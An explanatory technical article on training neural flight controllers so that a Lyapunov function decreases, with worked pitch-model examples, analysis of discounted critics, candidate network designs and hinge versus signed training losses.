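# Training neural flight controllers to decrease a Lyapunov function, and what stability guarantees follow

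## Flight controllers, neural policies and what stability means

A flight controller is software that turns measurements of an aircraft's motion into commands for its control surfaces, many times a second. A neural flight controller does this with a neural network whose weights are set by training. The basic requirement is stability, meaning that after a gust or a manoeuvre the aircraft settles back to the flight condition set by the pilot or autopilot. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove stability without solving the equations of motion. The method is to find a function that is zero at the desired state and positive at every other state, then show that its value decreases along every possible motion. Some researchers now train the network to make such a function decrease, adding a penalty whenever it doesn't. It is harder than it looks to determine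 how much of Lyapunov's guarantee still holds for a controller trained this way.

*Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) traces the idea of neural flight control to the 1990s and describes the largest project, which NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B. During flights between 2006 and 2008, a network adapted the control law under structural damage and control-surface faults. With structural damage, it generally improved pitch performance considerably. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slightly better pitch response to a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's own corrections feed the oscillation. The project left engineers worried about complexity and about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions. Emami and colleagues write that nobody could mathematically analyse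 the stability of older designs in which one network is the entire controller.

### The control loop

Pitch, the nose-up and nose-down motion, is the simplest case. At constant speed, its state is a pair of numbers, (α, q). The angle of attack, α, is the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going. *Swarm-optimized Adaptive Augmentation of Missile Autopilot* (2025) defines it as the pitch angle minus the flight-path angle, so an aircraft with its nose 10° above the horizon, climbing along a 4° path, has an angle of attack of 6°. The pitch rate, q, is how fast the nose rotates, in degrees per second.

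Sensors measure the state. In *Robust control for uncertain air-to-air missile systems* (2024), a vane in the airflow measures α and an inertial measurement unit measures q. Shamma and Cloutier (1993), in *Gain-Scheduled Missile Autopilot Design Using Linear Parameter Varying Transformations*, say that gyros supply q but that in practice the autopilot has to estimate α. The policy, the function that maps measured state to control command, then computes a deflection δ for the control surface, which on a missile is a tail fin.

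An actuator moves the surface, with some delay and within limits. In the pitch model in *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025), the actuator has a time constant of 0.005 s (it covers about 63% of a commanded change in that time), a top speed of 600° per second and a deflection limit of ±20°. The controller issues a command every 0.001 s, so the surface can move at most 0.6° between commands. The deflected surface changes the forces on the airframe, α and q change in response, and the sensors measure the new values. Stability is a property of this whole loop, called the closed loop, so the same network could be stable on one airframe and unstable on another, or lose stability with a slower actuator. In a companion paper, *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025), Li and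 van Kampen assume full, noise-free measurements of the state, an assumption they call ideal.

### Actor, critic and discount factor

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The controller flies the aircraft, usually in simulation, a cost function scores each step, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the total cost. For pitch control, the cost of a step is typically the squared tracking error plus a small multiple of the squared command.

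Many of these systems use two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the total future cost from a given state, with later costs counting for less:

J = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

Here c₀ is the cost of the present step, c₁ is the cost of the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In the companion paper by Li and van Kampen, γ is 0.6, so a cost ten steps ahead has a weight of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Each step lasts 0.001 s, so ten steps take 0.01 s.

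The critic's training rests on a consistency requirement: its estimate now should equal the cost of this step plus γ times its estimate at the next state. Suppose the critic outputs 5 now and 4 at the next state, and the step costs 2. The second quantity is 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4, and the mismatch of 0.6 drives the correction to the critic's weights. The actor's weights move in whatever direction lowers the step cost plus the discounted estimate. (Much of the literature has rewards to maximise in place of costs to minimise, which changes only the sign.)

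A low value of the objective function does not prove that the aircraft settles. Tedrake (2024) points out in *Underactuated Robotics* that optimal control of nonlinear systems is hard, and that in many cases any controller guaranteed to do the task would be good enough, even if it is not optimal.

### Equilibrium, stability and region of attraction

The closed loop is described by a function f of the state x. In continuous time f gives the rate of change, ẋ = f(x), and in discrete time it gives the next state, x(k+1) = f(x(k)). An equilibrium is a state the aircraft stays in once it is there, so f(x) = 0 in continuous time and f(x) = x in discrete time. The definitions below put the equilibrium at x = 0 without loss of generality, since the state can always be measured as a deviation from it.

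Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the standard definitions. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a starting distance r such that any motion starting within r of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and motions that start close enough also converge to it. The definition requires both conditions because in some systems every motion that starts nearby eventually converges, but even an arbitrarily small disturbance can cause a large excursion first. An aircraft that pitched up to 40° after even the smallest disturbance and then settled would meet the convergence condition but would not be stable.

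An equilibrium that is not stable is unstable. Course slides by Mitra (2026) describe "unstable" more narrowly, as a state that grows without bound. An aircraft that departs from level flight into a steady oscillation of fixed size is unstable under the definition of Bof and colleagues, even though the oscillation stays bounded.

Asymptotic stability guarantees convergence only from some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which may be tiny. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the aircraft returns to equilibrium, and in aviation its size can matter more than its existence. Slides from the University of Minnesota discuss the F/A-18 Hornet. The US Navy lost many of the A to D models to an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf, although classical linear analysis, which examines only small deviations, had found no performance issue with the control laws.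 Revised laws on the later E/F model appear to have fixed the problem, and the Minnesota group used nonlinear analysis to estimate the region of attraction under both sets of laws.

### Lyapunov's conditions, and why they force convergence

A Lyapunov candidate is any function V of the state that someone proposes as a measure of distance from equilibrium. It earns the name Lyapunov function, in the strict sense needed here, if two things hold in a region around the equilibrium:

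- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state in the region.
- V decreases from every state in the region except the equilibrium. In continuous time this means V̇(x) < 0, and in discrete time V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0.

The second requirement is the decrease condition, which can be checked at a state without simulating the future. In continuous time, the chain rule gives V̇ from the gradient of V and the equations of motion at that state. In discrete time, one step of the model is enough. If V is continuous and both conditions hold, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If V never increases but may stay constant (≤ in place of <), the theorem guarantees stability but not convergence.

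The proof has two parts, and the first shows that the state cannot escape a sublevel set, which is the set of all states at which V is below a chosen value c. Here c must be small enough that the set is bounded and lies wholly inside the region where the decrease condition holds. In discrete time, V is lower at the next state than at the current one, so a state in the set stays in the set. In continuous time, the state moves without jumps, so it could leave only if V rose to c, and V cannot rise. The set must lie wholly inside the region because, if V also dipped below c somewhere outside it, a discrete step could land there, where the decrease condition does not apply. Since V is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, choosing a smaller c can keep the state as close to the equilibrium as desired, which is what stability means.

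Proving convergence takes a second argument. V keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. Suppose L were positive. The state would then stay in a shell where V lies between L and its starting value. This shell is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium, so the drop in V per step, which is continuous and positive there, has a smallest value d greater than zero. But if V fell by at least d at every step, it would eventually fall below L. For example, starting from V = 10 with d = 0.01, this would happen within 1,000 steps. So L is zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium, the only state in the set where V = 0. Bof and colleagues give the full proof for discrete time.

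The sublevel set is also an inner estimate of the region of attraction, meaning that every state in it returns to the equilibrium, though some states outside it may return too.

### A worked example: the pitch model with the surface at zero

Li and van Kampen print these equations for the pitch motion of an air vehicle weighing 204.3 kg and flying at about 948 m/s, with angles in degrees. Multiplying out the physical constants in their table gives

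α̇ = 3.569 cos(α) [φ_z(α) − 0.034δ] + q

q̇ = 65.16 [φ_m(α) − 0.206δ]

where φ_z(α) = 0.000103α³ − 0.00945α|α| − 0.170α describes the aerodynamic force, and φ_m(α) = 0.000215α³ − 0.0195α|α| − 0.051α the pitching moment. To linearise at the equilibrium, hold the surface at δ = 0 and keep only the terms proportional to α and q, since near zero the others are much smaller. With 3.569 × 0.170 = 0.607 and 65.16 × 0.051 = 3.323, the result is

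α̇ = −0.607α + q

q̇ = −3.323α

The minus sign in the second line means that a nose-up deviation produces a nose-down moment. *Modelling and Control of Subsonic Missile for Air-to-Air Interception* (2024) gives the same condition for static stability, that the slope of pitching moment against angle of attack must be negative so that the moment opposes the deviation. Solving this linear system exactly gives an oscillation with a period of about 3.5 s, whose amplitude halves every 2.3 s. The linear model is therefore asymptotically stable, even if a particular candidate Lyapunov function fails to decrease along its trajectories. Three candidates follow.

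| Candidate V | Its rate of change V̇ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| α² + q² | −1.214α² − 4.646αq | rises at some states |
| 3.323α² + q² | −4.034α² | never rises, but is flat where α = 0 |
| 3.56α² − αq + 1.16q² | about −α² − q² | falls everywhere except at the equilibrium |

The first is ordinary squared distance, probably the first thing anyone would try. At α = 1° and q = −1° per second, V̇ is −1.214 + 4.646 = +3.43 per second, so V is rising even though the airframe is settling. V rises whenever α and q have opposite signs and q is more than about a quarter of α in size, which covers 42% of all directions in the (α, q) plane. The swings in q are nearly twice as large as the swings in α, so the motion spirals inward along stretched ellipses and repeatedly crosses circles of constant V in the outward direction.

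Weighting α² by 3.323 matches the measure to the ellipses, and the cross terms cancel. The resulting V behaves like mechanical energy. Slides from Lund University give the example of a mass on a spring with a damper, whose energy falls at the rate b|ẋ|³ and so momentarily stops falling at each turning point, where the speed is zero. In the pitch model, V stops falling when α = 0. LaSalle's theorem still guarantees convergence if V never rises and the system can stay where V̇ = 0 only at the equilibrium. The pitch model meets the second condition because α̇ = q when α = 0, so the state leaves that line immediately unless q is also zero.

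The third candidate needs no such help. We find it by requiring V̇ = −α² − q², which gives three linear equations for the three coefficients (the table shows rounded values). This method works for every asymptotically stable linear system; Bof and colleagues prove the discrete-time version. No comparable general method exists for nonlinear systems.

So a rising candidate does not prove instability, because the system may be unstable or the candidate may simply be the wrong one. Schmidt's lecture notes explain that Lyapunov's theorem gives a sufficient condition, so nothing follows from a candidate that fails it. Proving instability requires a stronger condition, which in the version given in Reed College's *Liapunov functions* is that V rises at every state around the equilibrium. Squared distance does not meet that condition here, because it rises at some states and falls at others.

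The choice of V also decides how large a region one can certify. Go back to the full nonlinear equations, still with δ = 0. At 1° the term in α|α| already adds 38% to the restoring moment, and the third candidate, strictly falling in the linear model, rises at α = 1°, q = −1° per second. Its decrease condition does hold throughout the sublevel set V < 1, which reaches only about half a degree in α and one degree per second in q. The energy-like candidate does far better once it includes the full moment curve. The function

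V = 3.323α² + 0.847|α|³ − 0.0070α⁴ + q²

never rises anywhere within ±20°, the range over which the aerodynamic formulas hold. With LaSalle's argument it certifies a region that extends to 20° in angle of attack and roughly 84° per second in pitch rate. The airframe and the equations are the same in both cases.

Whether the airframe in this example is stable depends on the sign of one term. Shamma and Cloutier (1993) give what looks like the same missile model, with the same aerodynamic coefficients except that their moment formula has +0.051α where both Delft papers have −0.051α. They also describe the airframe as statically unstable at α = 0 and stable only at higher angles. Their units give a moment factor of about 635 rather than 65; the Delft version seems to lack a factor of g that would convert kilograms to newtons. With the 1993 values and the fin fixed, a small deviation doubles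 in about 0.13 s, so the uncontrolled airframe has no Lyapunov function at α = 0. The algebra above is correct for the Delft equations as printed, but it is safer to treat it as a textbook exercise than as a description of a missile.

### Every state in the region, or a sample of them

The decrease condition covers every one of the infinitely many states in a region, but a training program can evaluate its loss at only finitely many of them. Li and van Kampen, for example, start from a decrease condition for all x, then minimise a loss summed over a finite, discretised set of states.

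The second candidate in the table shows that a test of sampled states can miss a violation of the decrease condition. Euler's method, which Li and van Kampen use to get a discrete-time model, advances the linear pitch model by adding 0.001 s times the state's rate of change to the present state. From α = 0 and q = 1° per second, the next state has α = 0.001° and the same q, so V = 3.323α² + q² rises from 1 to 1.0000033. V rises only where α is less than about 3% of q in magnitude, which is a pair of thin wedges containing 1.8% of all directions. A program that tested 100 states in random directions would miss both wedges about 16% of the time and wrongly pass the candidate.

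This does no harm here, because the stepped model still converges and the third candidate still falls at every step. A few lines of algebra are also enough to locate the wedges. With a nonlinear airframe and a neural policy, nobody knows in advance where the failures are or how thin they are, and the training states are rarely an even sample, because they come from wherever the aircraft flew. A decrease loss of zero shows only that V fell at the states the program tried. Lyapunov's theorem requires V to fall at the states in between as well, and showing this takes formal verification, a computation that proves the condition for the whole region at once.

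## Choosing the function that should decrease

Lyapunov's theorem leaves the choice of V open. The designer chooses V first because the training loss, the check and the proof all depend on it. V can come from a linear design, the learner's existing critic, or a separate network trained to serve as V.

### Quadratics and energy functions

A quadratic is the usual starting point. For the pitch model it has the form p₁α² + p₂αq + p₃q², with three coefficients to find; a model with six states has 21. Control engineers often get the coefficients by linearising the aircraft around the equilibrium and designing a linear-quadratic regulator, the linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared commands. The design equations give both the controller and a quadratic. This quadratic suits neural training because some projects first train the network to copy that regulator.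 *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) does so because joint training from random weights often fails to converge. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) pretrains both the policy and the candidate function to match the linear-quadratic solution.

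If the linearised loop is asymptotically stable, some quadratic also falls along the full nonlinear motion, at least near the equilibrium. The trouble is how near. In the Delft pitch model with the surface fixed, the quadratic held up only to about half a degree. Its sublevel sets are ellipses, and no choice of coefficients will bend an ellipse to follow the true region of attraction. Training can at least look for the best ellipse. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

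V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)

where x* is the equilibrium, ε a small positive number, I the identity matrix and R a matrix of trainable weights. This equals ε times the squared distance from x*, plus the squared length of R(x − x*), so it is positive away from x* whatever values training gives R.

Energy functions can cover a larger region, as the one built from the pitch model's moment curve did, but that example held the control surface at zero. A policy that responds to both α and q changes the moment at every state, so there is no simple stored energy to write down. The problem is worse on a statically unstable airframe like the one Shamma and Cloutier describe, because the airframe's own moment pushes the nose away from α = 0. The energy then drops as α leaves zero, so the function fails the positivity condition whether or not it decreases along trajectories.

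### The critic, and what discounting does to it

An actor-critic program has already trained a function that is small where little cost remains and large where a lot does, which makes the critic an obvious candidate. Without discounting it would be close to ideal. The consistency requirement would read V(x) = c + V(x'), where c is the cost of this step and x' the next state, so V would drop at every step by exactly c. With a discount factor the requirement is V(x) = c + γV(x'), and rearranging it gives

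V(x') − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − c] / γ

*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) uses this identity to show when an exact critic is a Lyapunov function. The critic falls only at states where c is larger than (1 − γ)V(x), which is a weighted average of the present cost and all future costs. It rises wherever the present cost is below that average.

The smallest example has one state: x' = 2x + u, with step cost x² + u². Left alone, the state doubles at every step. The example comes from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, and a few lines of algebra solve it. Try a critic of the form V = px². The best command minimises x² + u² + γp(2x + u)², which gives

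u = −2γp x / (1 + γp), and so x' = 2x / (1 + γp)

Substituting this command into the consistency requirement gives p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp). The loop is stable if the multiplier 2/(1 + γp) is below 1, that is, if γp > 1. When γp = 1, the equation for p gives p = 3, so γ = 1/3. The optimal policy therefore stabilises the system only if γ exceeds 1/3.

| γ | Critic V | Optimal command u | Next state x' | State after 10 steps from x = 1 |
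|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.84x² | −0.92x | 1.08x | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 3.56x² | −1.28x | 0.72x | 0.04 |
| 1 | 4.24x² | −1.62x | 0.38x | 0.00007 |

At γ = 0.3 the state grows tenfold in 30 steps even though the policy is exactly optimal. The cost grows by 17% per step, but the discount cuts its weight by 70% per step, so each step adds about 35% as much to the total as the step before. From x = 1 the total is 2.84, compared with 2.92 for a policy with a multiplier of 0.9, which does stabilise the system. The difference is under 3%, and a learner's ordinary approximation errors could easily hide it.

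Any command between −x and −3x would have made x² fall. Control theorists call x² a control Lyapunov function because, at every state except the equilibrium, some available command lowers it. Its existence means the system can be stabilised, but the policy still has to pick one of those commands. At γ = 0.3, the optimal command is just outside the range from −x to −3x.

de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, explain what the critic does prove in linear problems like this one. It is a Lyapunov function for a different loop, in which each next state is multiplied by √γ. At γ = 0.3 that factor is 0.55, and 0.55 × 1.08 = 0.59, so the imaginary loop settles quickly while the real one diverges.

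For a system with one state, the critic px² decreases exactly when the loop is stable, but with two states the critic can increase even though the loop is stable. Gaitsgory and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.334 in which every motion converges, yet the critic increases by 0.0027 in one step from the state (0.109, 0.994). The two thresholds are close in this example, since the loop is stable from γ of about 0.312 and the critic is a Lyapunov function from 0.3342. They are much further apart in an example from de Brusse and colleagues, where the loop is stable for every γ above 0.12 but the critic is a Lyapunov function only from 0.97. That loop is also stable for γ below 0.02 and unstable between 0.02 and 0.12, so raising γ can make a stable loop unstable before making it stable again.

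Postoyan and colleagues fix the critic by adding a quadratic term. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) reports that a set of matrix inequalities gives both this term and a threshold for γ, above which the sum is a Lyapunov function. On x' = 2x + u the threshold is 0.809, although the unmodified critic already decreases for every γ above 1/3. The threshold is too high because the inequalities use the undiscounted solution rather than the policy for the γ in question. In this example, the threshold approaches its lowest value as the added term shrinks towards zero. The term is needed when the step cost does not depend on some of the state variables, because the critic alone may not decrease at states where the current cost is zero.

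Long and colleagues lower the threshold by requiring only a multi-step decrease. De Brusse and colleagues keep the one-step condition but let the added quadratic term be negative in some directions. They prove that, for linear systems, a suitable term exists exactly when the loop is stable. Finding that term is as hard as finding a Lyapunov function from scratch, because the term equals a valid Lyapunov function minus γ times the critic. For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues train a neural network as the added term.

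For nonlinear systems in general, Postoyan and colleagues prove a weaker property. Under their assumptions, for any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, a γ close enough to 1 brings all of those starts into that neighbourhood. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the length of a time step. Gaitsgory and colleagues give a threshold for the case where the cost is the squared deviation. If some controller can keep the deviation after k steps below Lωᵏ times its starting size, the optimal policy is stabilising when γ exceeds (L² − 1)/(L² − ω²). For an aircraft whose deviation may first grow by half (L = 1.5) and then shrinks by 0.1% per step of 0.001 s (ω = 0.999), the threshold is 0.998. If the controller acts only every 0.1 s, the threshold for the same motion is 0.87. Li and van Kampen use a γ of 0.6 with 0.001 s steps, which is far below 0.998. Their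 loop may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary, but a theorem of this kind does not justify using their critic as V.

### Networks that are positive by construction

A separate network avoids the discounting problem because it isn't defined in terms of the cost. But an ordinary network can output any number at any state, including negative ones. Wei and colleagues subtract the network's output at the equilibrium, which makes V zero there, and use a loss term to encourage positive values elsewhere. They then have to verify both that V is positive away from the equilibrium and that it decreases.

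Gaby, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Lyapunov-Net*, build positivity into the formula:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖

Here φ is any network with a single output, β is a small positive number and ‖x‖ is the distance from the equilibrium at zero. Both terms are zero at x = 0. Everywhere else the first is never negative and the second is positive, so V is a Lyapunov candidate for any weights. For example, suppose β = 0.01 and φ outputs 0.7 at the equilibrium and 0.4 at a state a distance 2 away. Then V = |0.4 − 0.7| + 0.01 × 2 = 0.32 at that state. According to Gaby and colleagues, an older design that squares the network's output needs zero biases, weight matrices of full column rank and a restricted choice of activation functions.

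Long and colleagues use β‖x‖² as the last term and combine the network with the critic J:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²

Subtracting J(0) matters because a trained critic rarely outputs exactly zero at the equilibrium.

The β term has a drawback, because plain distance may not decrease while the airframe settles. If β(α² + q²) is added to the linearised pitch model's quadratic, 3.56α² − αq + 1.16q², the sum decreases everywhere only if β is below about 0.56. Yang and colleagues loosen this restriction in their network version of V by making the distance term trainable too, with the same matrix εI + RᵀR.

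Positivity also doesn't prevent V from having a second low point. With a single state, φ(x) = sin x and β = 0.01, the version with β‖x‖² gives V = 0.10 at x = π and 1.02 at x = π/2, halfway to the equilibrium. An aircraft's state changes continuously, so from π it could reach zero only by first passing through these higher values of V. In continuous time, no policy can make V fall at π, however long it is trained.

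Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, rule this out with an input-convex network, one whose output is a convex function of its input. They developed it for learning models of motion, and others have since used it for controllers. Each layer computes

zᵢ₊₁ = σᵢ(Uᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ)

where the entries of Uᵢ cannot be negative and σᵢ is a convex activation function that never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying σᵢ keeps it so; layer by layer, the final output g(x) is convex. The candidate is

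V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖²

where σ is convex, never decreases, is never negative and equals zero at zero. The sum is strictly convex, so its only minimum is at the equilibrium.

A drawback is that the sublevel sets are convex too, while a real region of attraction may have dents or bends. Manek and Kolter suggest applying an invertible function F to x before g, which bends the sublevel sets without creating new minima in g. However, their formula does not apply F to the ε‖x‖² term, so if F curls a sublevel set back towards the equilibrium, the sum can have a second minimum. Using ε‖F(x) − F(0)‖² instead would avoid that.

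The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network that Ledesma Martin and Pauli test goes further and keeps only the bending:

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

The network G multiplies the distance between any two states by at least μ and at most ν. V therefore lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖², and again has a single minimum. The ratio ν/μ limits how stretched a sublevel set can be. With the standard values μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the farthest point on its boundary is at most four times as far from the equilibrium as the nearest. The extra flexibility doesn't always produce a larger certified region. After verification, this design had the largest regions for a pendulum, but a plain quadratic had the largest for a path-following vehicle.

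### When the target moves

All of these candidates are zero at one fixed equilibrium. An autopilot usually has to follow a commanded angle of attack, so the natural input to V is the tracking error, e = α − α_ref. Zero error is often not an equilibrium, even for a constant target. To hold α at 5° in the Delft pitch model, the surface deflection δ must stay at about −3.5° and the nose must keep rotating at 3.4° per second. A policy that receives only the error, and commands zero when the error is zero, will drift off the target. A critic trained on a cost with a δ² term will also be nonzero at zero error. For a constant target, the solution is to compute the steady state x* and steady command u*, then measure the state and command relative to them. Yang and colleagues set the command to φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, clipped to the actuator's limits, so the policy outputs exactly u* at x*.

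When the reference moves, there may be no fixed point to measure from. Li and van Kampen find that the error's rate of change is generally not zero when the error is zero. The point where the rate is zero moves with the reference and, during online learning, with the actor's weights. They call this point a moving equilibrium, although their definition requires an equilibrium to stay fixed for all time.

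A first-order lag shows the size of the effect. Suppose the closed loop moves α towards the reference at a rate of 2 per second, so α̇ = 2(α_ref − α). The error then obeys

ė = −2e − α̇_ref

The reference in the Delft simulations is a sine wave with an amplitude of 10° and a period of 10 s, so its top speed is 6.28° per second. If the reference kept moving at that speed, the error would settle where 2e = −6.28, at e = −3.14°. Starting from perfect tracking, V = e² would climb from 0 to 9.9 and stay there. V would rise at every error between −3.14° and 0, even though the loop is stable and any deviation from −3.14° halves every 0.35 s. With the actual sine wave, the error swings between about −3° and +3°, and V rises to 9 and returns to zero twice in each period.

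A designer could remove the lag by adding α̇_ref/2 to the reference, which turns the error equation into ė = −2e. This works only if the reference's speed is known and the model is accurate. A faster loop only shrinks the error, which settles at 0.31° when the loop's rate is 20 per second.

The other option is to accept a weaker guarantee, ultimate boundedness, in which errors end up within a bound and stay there. Wei and colleagues prove it for systems under bounded disturbances by requiring V to decrease only beyond some distance from the equilibrium. The reference's motion can be treated as such a disturbance. In the lag example, e² decreases whenever the error's magnitude exceeds 3.14°, so the error eventually stays within any larger bound. With more than one state, the bound also depends on the shape of V, because the state can move to the far end of an elongated sublevel set. A Polyak-Łojasiewicz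 candidate with μ = 0.5 and ν = 2 could give a bound four times the distance beyond which V decreases.

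## Writing the decrease condition into the training loss

The decrease condition is either true or false at a given state, but gradient descent needs a number that it can lower a little at a time. The usual choice is the amount by which the condition fails:

loss(x) = max(0, V(x') − (1 − a)V(x))

Here x' is the next state under the current policy, and a is the fraction by which V must fall in one step. This term, called a hinge, is zero wherever V falls by at least that fraction and equals the shortfall elsewhere. The training program averages it over a batch of states and usually adds the result, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary loss.

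### Two updates on the one-state system

Take x' = 2x + u again, with the policy u = −kx, so that k is the only weight to train. Let V = x² and a = 0.1. The next state is (2 − k)x, and the loss becomes

x² · max(0, (2 − k)² − 0.9)

While the loss is positive, its slope with respect to k is −2(2 − k)x². Each update subtracts the step size, 0.1, times this slope. Starting from k = 0.8 and training on the single state x = 1 gives:

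| | k | Next state from x = 1 | Hinge loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.54 | −2.4 |
| After one update | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.0216 | −1.92 |
| After two updates | 1.232 | 0.768 | 0 | 0 |

After the first update, V falls by about 8%, less than the required 10%, so the loss is still positive. The second update raises k above 1.051, which meets the requirement, and training stops. Any k between 1.051 and 2.949 would have met the requirement.

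At x = 0.1 the loss and its slope are both 100 times smaller than at x = 1. The first update moves k only from 0.8 to 0.8024, and reaching zero loss takes 118 updates. A batch of mixed states therefore trains the policy mostly on large deviations, although asymptotic stability depends on what happens close to the equilibrium. Dividing the loss by V(x) removes the factor x² and gives every state the same weight. However, small errors near the equilibrium then produce very large losses, because V(x) is almost zero there.

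### Signed terms, weights and multipliers

Li and van Kampen leave out the floor at zero. They start with the change in V, V(x') − V(x), add an allowance for the states between their grid points, and multiply the sum by a weight λ. They then drop −V(x) and the allowance, since neither depends on the actor's parameters, and keep λV(x').

In the example, this signed term has the slope −2λ(2 − k)x², which is zero only at k = 2. At k = 1.232, where the hinge penalty has stopped, the slope is still −1.54 for λ = 1 and x = 1. Training therefore continues towards a policy that cancels the whole deviation in one step, which on an aircraft would require violent movements of the control surface. A margin also has no effect on the policy when the term is signed, because a margin works by shifting the point at which the hinge penalty stops, and a signed term has no such point.

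In practice other costs hold k back, and the weight decides where it ends up. Suppose the program minimises the squared command u² plus λ times one of the two terms, at x = 1:

| λ | Signed term: k | Next state | Hinge: k | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33x | 0.67 | 1.33x |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00x | 1.00 | 1.00x |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67x | 1.05 | 0.95x |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.18x | 1.05 | 0.95x |

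If the weight λ is too small, both versions settle on a policy that fails to stabilise the system, because using less command effort reduces the loss by more than the penalty adds. With a large weight, the hinge version stops at the required decrease, while the signed version keeps using more command effort to make the decrease faster. In this example, the hinge gives the same policy for any λ above about 1.11, so its weight needs less careful tuning.

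A third method treats the decrease as a constraint and lets the program find the weight. After each policy update it sets

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (V(x') − (1 − a)V(x)))

so λ grows while V falls too slowly and shrinks when V falls faster than necessary. In the example it settles at 1.108, with k at 1.051. That is the signed term again, with the one weight that makes it stop in the right place. Li and van Kampen call their λ a Lagrangian multiplier, the name for a weight found this way, but they set it by hand, at 500 for one actor and 0.1 for the other.

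The decrease can also go into the reward, which suits algorithms that treat the aircraft as a black box. Here the floor matters even more. If the penalty at each step is λ[V(x') − V(x)], the discounted total over a flight works out to

−λV(x₀) + λ(1 − γ) × (the discounted sum of V at all later states)

The first part depends only on the starting state, so no policy can change it. With γ = 0.99, the second part has only 1% of its intended weight. A hinge in the reward prevents this cancellation because increases and decreases in the Lyapunov function no longer offset each other.

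The decrease condition and the ordinary cost lead to the same policy in one case. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) takes V to be the optimal undiscounted critic and requires it to fall by at least the full step cost, including the cost of the command. In the example, V = 4.24x² must fall by at least x² + u², which only the optimal policy, k = 1.618, achieves. The 10% requirement on x² accepts a wide range of policies, so the cost determines which of them training favors.

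### How the gradient reaches the policy

To change a policy weight θ, the program must know how V at the next state depends on it. The chain rule splits this into three factors:

(change in V per change in x') × (change in x' per change in u) × (change in u per change in θ)

In the one-state example, the three factors are 2x', 1 and −x. Backpropagation through the two networks supplies the first and third. The second describes how the aircraft's next state responds to the control input. In the Delft pitch model, holding one extra degree of surface deflection for one 0.001 s step changes the pitch rate by −0.0134° per second and the angle of attack by only −0.00012°.

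When the equations of motion are known, the program differentiates them, as in Yang and colleagues' work. Li and van Kampen use an incremental model, a local approximation of how the next state responds to changes in state and command that takes little computation. An error in the size of the middle factor changes the length of the update, at least with a single command. An error in its sign is much worse. If the program used the incorrect model x' = 2x − u, the first update in the example would reduce k from 0.8 to 0.56, and the state would grow faster.

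A critic that takes both the state and the command as inputs needs no model. Its derivative with respect to the command replaces the product of the first two factors, though it is only as good as the critic. Finally, policy-gradient methods do not use the derivative. The policy picks its commands partly at random, and training makes a command more likely if it turned out better than average. This works with any simulator but requires many more trials.

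### States from which no policy can recover

So far u could be as large as necessary, but a control surface can move only as far as its stops, so we now require |u| ≤ 1. From x = 1.5, the best available command is −1, and the next state is 2. From x = 1, the same command only holds the state in place. If |x| > 1, the state moves away from the origin whatever the policy does. V can fall by 10% only if |x| ≤ 0.951.

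A hinge loss applied at x = 1.5 can therefore never fall below 4 − 0.9 × 2.25 = 1.975, whatever the command. If the program clips the command sharply at ±1, this state adds only a constant to the loss and does no other harm. But many policies limit the command smoothly, for example with u = −tanh(kx). The loss at 1.5 then keeps falling slightly as k grows, so training keeps raising k. With a step size of 0.1, training on this state alone raises k past 3 in about 1,100 updates. Near the equilibrium, where the policy could have met the decrease condition, the next state is (2 − k)x, so beyond k = 3 each step overshoots to a larger deviation on the other side. A sample at x = 0.1 produces no opposing gradient until k reaches 3.04, by which time the equilibrium is already unstable.

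The remedy is to require the decrease only inside a sublevel set, V(x) < ρ. Yang and colleagues write the loss as

max(0, min(D(x) + c₀H(x'), ρ − V(x)))

where D(x) is the hinge from the start of this section, H(x') measures how far the next state lands outside the training box, and c₀ is a weight. Outside the sublevel set ρ − V(x) is negative, so the whole expression is zero. With V = x² and ρ = 0.9, the state x = 1.5 drops out. At x = 0.5 and k = 0.8, the hinge is 0.135 and ρ − V is 0.65, so the loss is the ordinary hinge. The H term is there because the box may cut off part of the sublevel set, and a state could otherwise leave the box while V was falling.

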